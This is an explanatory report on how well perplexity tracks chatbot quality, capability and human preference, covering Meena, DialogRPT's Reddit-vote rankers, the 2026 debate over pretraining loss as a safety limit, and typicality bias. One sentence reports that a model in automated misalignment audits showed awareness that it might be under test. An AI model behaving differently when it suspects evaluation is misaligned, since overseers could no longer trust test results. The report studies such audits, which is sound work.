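Choosing the most probable of 20 candidate replies gave an SSA about 10 points higher than using a single random reply, so probability helped identify better replies. But with 400 candidates, replies made less sense than with 20 and were hardly more specific, and searching directly for highly probable replies produced repetitive ones.

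All the models in the study were trained on the same conversations and used the same vocabulary. This made their perplexities comparable but leaves open whether the trend would hold between models from different developers. Adiwardana and colleagues thought it unclear whether the nearly linear trend would continue at lower perplexities. They also noted that the static test consisted mostly of social chat, with no basic arithmetic or deeper factual questions. Each point on their charts is an average over a model's replies, and that average can follow perplexity even if individual replies do not.

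### Engagement and the XiaoIce comparison

The Meena study did not measure engagement, since nobody asked the judges whether they enjoyed the conversation or wanted to continue it. The researchers acknowledged that SSA leaves out empathy and suggested that future measures could also include humour. They cited earlier work by Abigail See and colleagues, whose chatbot scored close to humans for how engaging it was but not for how human it seemed.

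Their comparison with XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot, suggests the same thing. XiaoIce's developers designed it for long-term engagement, yet it had an interactive SSA of only 31 per cent, with 45 per cent of its replies sensible and 17 per cent specific. DialoGPT scored 48 per cent in the same kind of test, and two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56 per cent each. The volunteers who talked to XiaoIce still said it showed empathy and personality. Many of its generic replies had a fun tone, even when they had little to do with the conversation.

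*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* attaches several caveats to this score. The volunteers had no clear way to reset XiaoIce between conversations, and most of them shared one account on the social network Weibo. The XiaoIce team said both of these harmed its performance, because it builds a profile of each user. The team added that Weibo had recently been running a limited version of the chatbot. The paper also notes that generating dialogue is only one part of XiaoIce as a product, so a comparison on SSA arguably favours Meena.

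Mistakes by the judges probably don't explain the result, since four Mandarin-speaking volunteers from Google labelled a subset of the conversations and arrived at 36 per cent. But the study didn't measure how long people would have kept talking to XiaoIce or Meena, so the comparison makes it plausible that SSA and engagement can diverge but doesn't test whether they do.

### Pachocki's case for a common measure

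In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, revived the case for perplexity in a more general form. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the methods behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to compress a very large body of text.

Compressing text and predicting it are the same task. If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on the model can store it in about −log₂ p bits. Lowering perplexity from 2.47 to 2.14 therefore shortens the code from 1.30 to 1.10 bits per token. To shorten it further, the model must capture more of the regularities in the text, including those that come from facts and reasoning.

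Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and to use it in shared safety standards. Each company could commit to staying below a given level of predictive ability until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, lists the advantages Pachocki sees in perplexity. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and does not max out as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and developers can compute it before later training begins.

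OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss) of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It was measured on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures show how well the models predict code, not conversation. The table combines some of these figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one number.

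| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 reached a loss of 0.732. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without first writing out their reasoning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning author Raschka (2026) stresses that loss measures next-token prediction rather than success at a task, but finds it fascinating how well loss still matches the performance people perceive in practice.

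An independent test supports part of this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and the log-perplexity of their base models, with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and got much the same result whether the perplexities came from code, web pages or other text. This weakens one objection to OpenAI's chart, that newer models may look better merely because their developers trained them on more code.

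But at the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress happened without the base models getting better at predicting text.

### METR's reading of the data

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how quickly OpenAI's figures had fallen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

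Capability scores did not speed up in the same way, although they should have if a fixed rule linked them to perplexity. METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises their explanation as a difference in how much models benefit from producing more tokens. A model that gains a lot from working through a problem at length could score well on difficult tasks even if its base model predicts text no better than others do.

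The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Users would hardly have found the two models equally good, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from something other than lower loss.

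### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he objects to using it as a limit.

Kaplan's main reason is that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their outputs. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's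 Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Kaplan also warns against comparing the two companies' numbers directly. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The kind of common measure Pachocki wants would first require agreeing on a text and a unit.

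The second stage matters even more for conversation than these scores suggest, because models also learn there to be "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistants", in Kaplan's words. The people who judged Meena talked to the same network whose perplexity Google had measured, whereas someone using a chatbot in 2026 talks to a model that has changed a great deal since its developer measured the loss. Two assistants built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, even if one is curt and the other friendly.

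A better base model may still make the second stage of training work better. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through this stage at around the same time. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan regards this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test.

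All of these 2026 arguments link perplexity to capability. Pachocki, METR and Kaplan don't claim that people upvote, prefer or return to models with lower perplexity, and their data include no such reactions. A more capable assistant may well be more pleasant to talk to, but that separate claim needs evidence from users.

Another of Kaplan's objections assumes that users do not respond to loss itself. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company under a loss limit could raise its measured loss at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, and recover the performance later. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

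## The case that perplexity says little about which replies people reward

The evidence for lower perplexity, from Meena to the debate of 2026, concerns how sensible or capable a model is, not which of two replies people rewarded. In 2020, Gao and colleagues at Microsoft tested perplexity on single replies, using Reddit votes and follow-up comments as the measure of reward. Forward perplexity was no better than chance at picking the reply that drew more feedback, and reverse perplexity was slightly better than chance. DialogRPT, the set of models they trained on the feedback, did far better than either.

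### Pairs of Reddit comments

Gao and colleagues used pairs of replies to the same message, posted within an hour of each other, in which one reply had clearly received more feedback. The test instructions in Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* code repository set the minimum lead at 20 net upvotes for Updown and four for Width and Depth. The two replies must also be at least half the ranking apart, so with ten replies to a message, the best could be paired with the sixth but not the fifth. The paper describes a minimum gap as part of how the pairs were built, but the repository applies it only to validation and testing, so the training pairs include closer and noisier comparisons.

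Because clear gaps make pairs easier to order, a result near chance counts more heavily against a score.

The paper's abstract describes the training set as 133 million pairs of human feedback data. The breakdown inside the paper is less impressive:

| Task | Preferred reply | Other reply | Training pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | More direct replies | Fewer direct replies | 22.3 |
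| Depth | Longer thread below it | Shorter thread below it | 25.1 |
| Updown | More net upvotes | Fewer net upvotes | 40.7 |
| Human or random | Real reply to the message | Reply to some other message | 40.7 |
| Human or machine | Highly rated human reply | Reply by DialoGPT | 5.3 |

Only the first three rows compare feedback, and they add up to 88.1 million pairs. The other 46.0 million teach a model to recognise a genuine human reply, which is a different skill and turns out to matter a great deal. (The rows sum to 134.1 million, slightly more than the abstract's figure.)

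### The ranker and its rivals

Each feedback model has 354.8 million parameters and learns from the Bradley-Terry loss explained earlier, which compares the scores of the two replies. Gao and colleagues point out that training only to raise the favoured reply's score would usually collapse, because the network could minimise the loss by scoring everything highly. Each model trained for about 70 hours at a third of a million pairs an hour, or some 23 million pairs, so the Updown model probably stopped before completing one pass through its data.

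Gao and colleagues convert the model's output to a score between 0 and 1 to make it easier to read. Their example, mentioned earlier, has five possible replies to the message "I love NLP!"

| Reply | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too!" | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Agreement, with the reason that NLP is useful and powerful | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 |
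| A request to anyone for a good review paper | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 |
| An offer of a free textbook, with a link | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 |

The request for a review paper has the highest Width score, plausibly because many people could answer it in one line. The question about how NLP works has a high Depth score, which fits because an explanation would take several turns. Deleting the link from the textbook offer lowers its score only slightly, so the model's scores don't depend only on links.

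The alternatives to the learned measures are forward and reverse perplexity, computed with DialoGPT and its reverse model, and the two simple baselines described earlier, reply length and average feedback per word (the "bag of words"). The bag of words is informative by itself. Comments containing "lol", "wow", "nice" or "awesome" tend to draw little feedback of any kind. Question words are associated with longer threads, and "anyone" and "guys" with more direct replies.

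### Results on Reddit

The table gives pairwise accuracy on 5,000 test pairs per measure, with Spearman's rho in brackets.

| Score | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.513 (−0.009) | 0.508 (−0.004) | 0.488 (0.003) |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.571 (0.099) | 0.557 (0.063) | 0.560 (0.076) |
| Reply length | 0.595 (0.229) | 0.543 (0.134) | 0.531 (0.063) |
| Bag of words | 0.596 (0.234) | 0.584 (0.187) | 0.571 (0.134) |
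| DialogRPT | 0.752 (0.357) | 0.695 (0.317) | 0.683 (0.295) |

Given the standard error of about 0.007 worked out earlier, forward perplexity is 1.8 standard errors above chance on Width, 1.1 above on Depth and 1.7 below on Updown. On Width and Updown, its accuracy and its rho fall on opposite sides of chance, as one would expect from noise. Reverse perplexity is 8 to 10 standard errors above chance, so its relation to feedback is almost certainly real, though small. If the rough conversion given earlier holds, a rho of 0.099 means it orders about 53 per cent of random pairs correctly.

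In three comparisons, a model trained on one kind of feedback predicts another kind better than reverse perplexity does. The Updown model orders 65.9 per cent of Width pairs and 60.2 per cent of Depth pairs correctly, and the Depth model orders 58.8 per cent of Updown pairs correctly.

Accuracy understates the differences, because half of it comes free. Someone who has to guess which of two replies won lacks one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question with even odds. A pick that is right with probability a supplies

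information = 1 + a × log₂ a + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

bits. A pick that is always right supplies 1 bit, and a coin toss supplies none. On Width pairs, forward perplexity supplies about 0.0005 bits, reverse perplexity 0.015 and DialogRPT 0.19. DialogRPT's pick is therefore worth about 13 times as much as reverse perplexity's. The length of the reply, at 0.026 bits, is worth nearly twice as much as reverse perplexity. Even the 0.0005 may be nothing at all, since a coin toss tested on 5,000 pairs would appear to supply 0.00014 bits on average. The calculation does ignore the size of each gap in perplexity, and a very large gap might be more telling than a small one.

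An example from Microsoft Research shows that the most probable reply may not be the one ranked highest. Asked "Can we restart 2020?", DialoGPT gives its highest generation score, 0.496, to "Yes, we can." The Updown model, which predicts votes, ranks that reply sixth. It ranks first a suggestion to go back and start from the beginning, which has a generation score of 0.383. Across the ten replies in the example, the rank correlation between the two models' scores is −0.32. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the example compares a close relative of perplexity with predicted votes rather than actual ones.

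### Recognising a relevant reply

Reverse perplexity is much better at distinguishing real replies to a message from random ones. Gao and colleagues mixed the k real replies to a message with replies taken from elsewhere, ranked them all and measured the share of real replies that landed in the top k places, called Hits@k. On Reddit they used as many random replies as real ones, so random ordering would score 0.5. On the other three collections they ranked one real reply against 19 random ones, so random ordering would score 0.05.

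| Score | Reddit | DailyDialog | Twitter | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.560 | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.775 | 0.457 | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| BM25 (shared keywords) | 0.309 | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.117 |
| ConveRT (learned similarity) | 0.760 | 0.380 | 0.439 | 0.197 |
| DialogRPT | 0.886 | 0.621 | 0.548 | 0.479 |

The DialogRPT model in this table was trained on pairs of real and random replies, so it was trained for this task. Reverse perplexity involved no such training, yet it beat ConveRT, a network built for matching replies to messages, and came close to DialogRPT on PersonaChat. Forward perplexity did poorly even on this task, presumably because a bland reply to some other message is often more probable than a specific reply to this one.

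Reverse perplexity is good at telling whether a reply belongs to a message, but people wrote both replies in each feedback pair in answer to the same message, so there is little for it to detect. This helps to explain its weak results on feedback. The DialogRPT model trained only to tell real replies from random ones has the same problem, and its accuracy on the feedback pairs is no better than reverse perplexity's: 0.558 for Width, 0.552 for Depth and 0.522 for Updown.

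### What the judges preferred

A chatbot has to choose among its own replies, so Gao and colleagues also tested the scores on the 1,000 machine-written pairs that their five judges had compared. The combined score was

score(r) = π₀(r) × [w₁ × Width(r) + w₂ × Depth(r) + w₃ × Updown(r)]

Here π₀ is the output of the classifier that separates human replies from random and machine-written ones. The three weights were fitted to the judges' choices, using the ten-fold cross-validation described earlier.

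| Score | Accuracy (standard error) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.539 (0.033) | 0.082 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.548 (0.031) | 0.094 |
| Three feedback scores, without π₀ | 0.629 (0.014) | 0.201 |
| π₀ × Width | 0.749 (0.008) | 0.465 |
| π₀ × Depth | 0.762 (0.009) | 0.467 |
| π₀ × Updown | 0.760 (0.008) | 0.470 |
| π₀ × all three | 0.792 (0.010) | 0.518 |

Neither perplexity measure is clearly above chance, while the full combination is right almost four times out of five. The Reddit votes alone don't explain this accuracy, since the feedback scores reach only 0.629 without the classifier π₀. Adding the classifier brings a further 16 points, more than the 9 points that separate the feedback scores from forward perplexity. Which feedback score is combined with the classifier makes little difference. The paper gives no result for π₀ alone, which would show how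 much the votes add.

π₀ has probably learned the typical faults of DialoGPT. An earlier version, trained only on random replies, picked the human reply over DialoGPT's in just 41.3 per cent of pairs, so it usually rated DialoGPT's reply as more relevant. After Gao and colleagues added the machine-written examples, the figure rose to 88.0 per cent. The replies that the judges compared apparently came from DialoGPT too. A classifier that detects DialoGPT's faults can pick out its better replies, but it might be less useful on another chatbot's. Votes still had some influence on this training, because the human replies in the machine-written pairs were all highly rated.

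The fitted weights are also odd. For the three feedback scores without π₀, they are 1.0 for Updown, 0.48 for Depth and −0.50 for Width. Width, the feedback that DialogRPT predicts best on Reddit, therefore counts against a reply once the other two are taken into account. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a dislike of replies aimed at too broad an audience, and "does anyone else...?" would be strange in a private conversation. But Width and Depth overlap so heavily that their separate weights may not be stable.

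### How fair the comparison is

DialogRPT learned from millions of labelled pairs, while perplexity used no labels, so the gap between them partly reflects the benefit of labels. This matters less for forward perplexity's own result, which would be at chance even without a trained rival. Labels could not have helped it much either if feedback consistently rises or consistently falls with perplexity. Pairwise accuracy depends only on order, so rescaling perplexity to fit the votes would leave every pick unchanged. Labels could help if replies with middling perplexity got the most votes, or if researchers combined perplexity with something else, such as length.

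The paper reports results for forward and reverse perplexity separately, but not for the obvious combination, the weighted mixture of forward and reverse likelihood behind maximum mutual information. The weight could have been tuned on the same votes, and a tuned mixture might have beaten reverse perplexity alone. Matching DialogRPT would have been much harder, since each direction contributes so little.

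On the judges' pairs, the ensemble's three weights were fitted to the choices it was predicting, whereas perplexity had no fitted weights. With only three weights, several hundred pairs and cross-validation, there was little risk of overfitting. Perplexity had a more serious disadvantage because DialoGPT was scoring its own output. Every candidate was already reasonably probable under the model, so forward perplexity varied less than it would among replies from many sources.

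Another problem is that DialoGPT may well have trained on some of the comments it was scoring. Zhang and colleagues report that its training conversations come from Reddit between 2005 and 2017, and the test pairs come from 2013. The training data did not include vote counts, but they consisted of chains of comments, and a comment with many replies belongs to more chains. If popular comments appeared more often in training, they should have become easier to predict, which would make perplexity seem a better predictor of engagement than it is. Forward perplexity still did no better than chance. Repeated exposure may explain part of reverse perplexity's small lead. It may also have helped DialogRPT, which began from the same weights, but nobody has measured the effect.

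### Checks on other conversations

The Reddit result might reflect only a small model from 2019 or the habits of one website. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide a check with newer models in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They took 1,000 comparisons from each of several preference datasets and counted how often a model gave the preferred reply the higher likelihood. When they averaged likelihood over tokens, which ranks replies exactly as perplexity does, GPT-2 picked the preferred reply in 49.9 per cent of pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. Llama 2 7B did so in 52.1 per cent and Gemma 7B in 51.9 per cent. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so none of the three is clearly better than guessing.

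Chen and colleagues also trained several models further on the preferred replies alone, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. This did not surprise them, because a model trained only on good replies does not learn what makes the other replies worse. The method also performs poorly whether likelihood is averaged over tokens or totalled. Four assistants already trained on preferences picked the preferred reply in 53 or 54 per cent of pairs from another dataset using the average, and in only 40 to 42 per cent using the total. Preferred replies are usually longer, and total likelihood falls as replies get longer.

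*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that seems to contradict this. On replies from the same Anthropic collection, perplexity computed with a medium-sized GPT-2 averaged 21.46 for the preferred replies and 121.29 for the rejected ones. But a few extreme values can greatly raise an average perplexity. If 99 per cent of the rejected replies were exactly as predictable as the preferred ones, the remaining 1 per cent would need an average perplexity of only about 10,000 to produce the higher figure, and a few garbled or one-word replies could do that. A small number of very improbable replies is the most likely explanation, since GPT-2 did no better than chance at picking the preferred reply in each pair in the test by Chen and colleagues. In that case, high perplexity may identify a few plainly bad replies without helping to predict which of the rest people prefer.

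### Log-probability and summaries

A study of summaries supports this reading. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. The table shows how often, in per cent, various scores agreed with a labeller when the same model had written both summaries. "Supervised" models learned only from human-written summaries, and the log-probabilities come from supervised models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

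| Writer of the summaries | Log-probability (1.3B) | Log-probability (6.7B) | Greater length | Reward model (6.7B) | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 58.7 | 61.9 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 54.5 | 54.3 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Trained on feedback, 6.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B (news articles) | 45.7 | 47.6 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

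When the weakest model writes the replies, log-probability matches people's preferences more often than chance, by four to six standard errors. This margin shrinks when the model is larger and disappears when it has been trained on feedback. Log-probability may be detecting mistakes, such as sentences that drift off topic or contradict themselves, which better models make less often. The pairs also became harder to judge, as the lower agreement between labellers shows, but the reward model still beat chance on them by 12 points.

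Stiennon and colleagues found that using a larger model did not reliably make log-probability agree better with people. In the table, going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters improves agreement in the first row and makes almost no difference in the second and third.

This log-probability favours the shorter of two summaries in 64 to 74 per cent of pairs, which suggests that it is a total over all tokens, whereas perplexity is based on the average per token. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, especially of news articles, where log-probability predicted their choices worse than chance. Dividing by length might have improved its predictions somewhat. Summaries also have to be faithful to a text, unlike most small talk, so the study is evidence about likelihood and human preference in general more than about engaging conversation.

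### Ratings by paid judges

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021), the widest comparison of dialogue scores from this period, tested 23 automatic measures on ten collections of human ratings. Yeh and colleagues excluded perplexity because they had no access to the models that had written the replies. This prevented them from computing each reply's perplexity under the model that wrote it, but they could have scored every reply with a fixed outside model such as DialoGPT.

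Their nearest substitute is HolisticEval, which uses GPT-2 to judge coherence and fluency and a separate model to check for contradictions. The table shows its rank correlation with ratings of single replies, alongside those of DialogRPT and USL-H. USL-H combines checks of whether a reply is well formed, follows from the context and is likely, and it learns from everyday conversations without votes.

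| Replies rated | HolisticEval | DialogRPT | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | −0.12 | 0.11† | 0.34 |
| PersonaChat | 0.11† | −0.08† | 0.52 |
| ConvAI2 | −0.01† | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| DailyDialog (300 replies) | 0.02† | 0.04† | 0.09† |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Twitter | 0.00† | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| DailyDialog (600 replies) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Conversations with Meena and Mitsuku | 0.13 | −0.09† | 0.19 |

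† Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

HolisticEval's correlation with human ratings is close to zero on half of the collections. But when judges rated only whether a reply was coherent, its coherence score alone reached a correlation of 0.76, the highest of all the reference-free measures in that test. The Hits@k results were similar, in that reverse perplexity worked well for identifying fitting replies but poorly for predicting popular ones. However, Yeh and colleagues found that HolisticEval measured coherence poorly in the conversations with Meena and Mitsuku.

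DialogRPT's lead on Reddit did not carry over to judges who rated overall quality, and USL-H correlated better with their ratings on all eight collections. These results are a reason not to simply replace perplexity with a model of Reddit votes. The Reddit study supports its negative claim about perplexity better than it supports DialogRPT as a general measure of good conversation.

### The missing rerun

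Nobody appears to have repeated the Reddit comparison with a language model from 2025 or 2026. Doing so from scratch is now harder, because the archive of Reddit comments that Gao and colleagues used is no longer on its old server and Microsoft Research warns that the code for extracting the data no longer works. Llama 2 and Gemma are much stronger than DialoGPT but did no better on assistant conversations, which makes a dramatic reversal unlikely. However, nobody has tried either model on the Reddit pairs.

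The nearest recent work, *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), uses models such as Llama 3 8B to examine more than a million abstracts of scientific papers. Words like "create" and "paradigm" are more common in high-perplexity papers, while "confirm" and "follow" are more common in low-perplexity ones. If surprising papers also have more impact, as the title indicates, then choosing papers by low perplexity would tend to miss the most influential ones.

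## The case that likelihood does carry preference information when used differently

Ranking Reddit comments by perplexity did no better than chance, but a language model's probabilities could still contain information about what people like. That information might be too weak to notice when replies differ in other ways, or it might lie in the probability of something other than the reply. Researchers who suspect this have compared equally correct replies, scored the reactions a reply is likely to get, and measured how training on feedback changes a reply's probability.

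### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text to which a base model gives a high probability, even when that text is no better. They call this typicality bias and base it on findings from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, for example, and to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. In their model, a rater's score for a reply is

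s(c, r) = s_true(c, r) + α log π_ref(r | c) + ε(c)

where s_true is the reply's real quality, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and ε is noise that depends only on the context. If α is zero, typicality has no effect.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of assistant replies with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which reply had the higher helpfulness rating. The only predictor was the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

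The difference in average log-probability is the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities, so these weights can be converted into the effect of perplexity on a reply's odds of winning. With α = 0.57, halving a reply's perplexity multiplies its odds of winning by 2^0.57, or about 1.5. Between two otherwise equal replies, the one with half the perplexity would win about 60 per cent of the time.

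A gap of one standard deviation in average log-probability has a similar effect, with odds of 1.42 for Llama and 1.47 for GLM. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, always picking the more probable reply would be right in about 57 per cent of these pairs. The relation is almost certainly real (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for both models), but it accounts for few choices.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also took 2,500 reply pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters gave the preferred reply the higher likelihood.

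| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred reply more likely (per cent, range over five models) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2 |
| HelpSteer-v2 | People | 56.2–60.8 |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7 |

The standard error is about 1 point, so the lowest figure is not clearly above chance. The UltraFeedback row does not directly measure human preferences, because GPT-4 made the judgements.

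Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case α partly measures clarity. Length could have a similar effect. Raters often favour long replies, which also tend to have lower perplexity because models usually predict later words better with more context. The regression adjusts for neither clarity nor length. It is good evidence that raters somewhat favour probable replies, but weaker evidence that they favour them for feeling familiar.

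### How typicality bias changes a trained model

Even a weak bias can have a large effect once developers train a chatbot on it. They usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, here the base model. For a given context, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(r) × [s(r) − β log(π(r)/π_ref(r))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The same expression can be written as

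−β × Σ π(r) log( π(r) / [π_ref(r) × exp(s(r)/β)] )

and it is largest when π(r) is proportional to the term in square brackets. The best distribution is therefore

π*(r) ∝ π_ref(r) × exp(s(r)/β).

Now put the biased score into this formula. The noise ε is the same for every reply to a context, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) × log π_ref(r)), which is π_ref(r) raised to the power α/β. This gives

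π*(r) ∝ π_ref(r)^γ × exp(s_true(r)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and common replies become more dominant. Suppose three one-word replies are equally good and α is 0.57:

| Reply | Base model | After training, β = 0.5 (γ = 2.14) | After training, β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.678 | 0.966 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.227 | 0.032 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.002 |

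With β = 0.1, reply Z would need a lead of 0.61 in true quality to appear as often as X. With that lead, people judging on quality alone would choose Z over X 65 per cent of the time. Without typicality bias, Z would need only enough of a lead to win 52 per cent of such choices.

This example uses one-token replies because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole reply, while the estimates of α come from per-token averages. For longer replies, the estimated bias multiplies π_ref(r) by the reply's perplexity raised to the power −α/β. With β = 0.1, halving a reply's perplexity multiplies its weight by 52, whatever its length. The effect is still strong, but applying an exponent of 6.7 to the probability of a long reply would greatly exaggerate it.

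Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the derivation to explain why assistants often tell the same joke about coffee five times in a row. They propose asking the model for several replies and the probability of each, which increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This suggests that trained models can still produce variety, but it doesn't specifically test typicality bias, because other faults in training could also cause repetition.

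### Why Reddit votes gave a different result

The HelpSteer and Reddit studies differ in several ways, so any explanation of their different results is an inference. The HelpSteer raters judged helpfulness, whereas Reddit users vote for whatever they like, including jokes and provocations that work because they are unexpected. This is a plausible reason for typicality to count for less on Reddit.

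Holding correctness fixed probably explains little. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues used all 28,283 HelpSteer pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was still 0.46 to 0.49, and the four other datasets gave rates above chance without any control for correctness. Model size isn't a sufficient explanation either. Llama 3.1 405B is about a thousand times as large as the networks in the Reddit study, but models with only 4 billion parameters reached 57 to 62 per cent on three of the four datasets.

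Who wrote the text may also matter. Likelihood may mainly detect mistakes that machines make, and people wrote all the comments in the Reddit pairs. But models with up to 7 billion parameters were close to chance on Anthropic's machine-written replies too.

Chen and colleagues also tested newer models on a different set of Reddit comments, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In each pair, the preferred comment had more upvotes despite being posted later. Using average log-probability, 14 models picked the preferred comment in 41 to 45 per cent of the test pairs but in 56 to 60 per cent of the training pairs. Each sample had 1,000 pairs, so the test results are well below the range expected by chance and the training results are well above it.

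One possible reason is that the samples contain different mixes of forums. If probable comments do well in some forums and badly in others, these effects could cancel out in a large mixed collection like the one Gao and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain how the average could be near zero despite real effects in particular communities.

### Scoring the next turn

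Forward perplexity depends on how likely people are to write a reply, which may have little to do with how they would react to it. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, therefore left the reply's own probability aside. They added possible reactions after it and computed how likely DialoGPT was to produce each one:

FED(r) = Σ log p(positive reaction | c, r) − Σ log p(negative reaction | c, r)

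To score how interesting a reply is, for example, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialogue) uses positive reactions such as "Wow! Very interesting" and negative ones such as "That's really boring". It needs no training on ratings, although Mehri and Eskenazi slightly adjusted the reactions' wording using ten conversations.

They tested FED on 124 conversations, of which 40 were with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku and 40 between two people. Crowdworkers rated three replies from each conversation, then the conversation as a whole. With the best version of DialoGPT, FED's scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the overall ratings of replies and 0.44 with the overall ratings of conversations. For specific qualities of a reply, the correlation was 0.41 for how interesting it was and 0.32 for how engaging, but only 0.15 for relevance and 0.11 for whether it was understandable.

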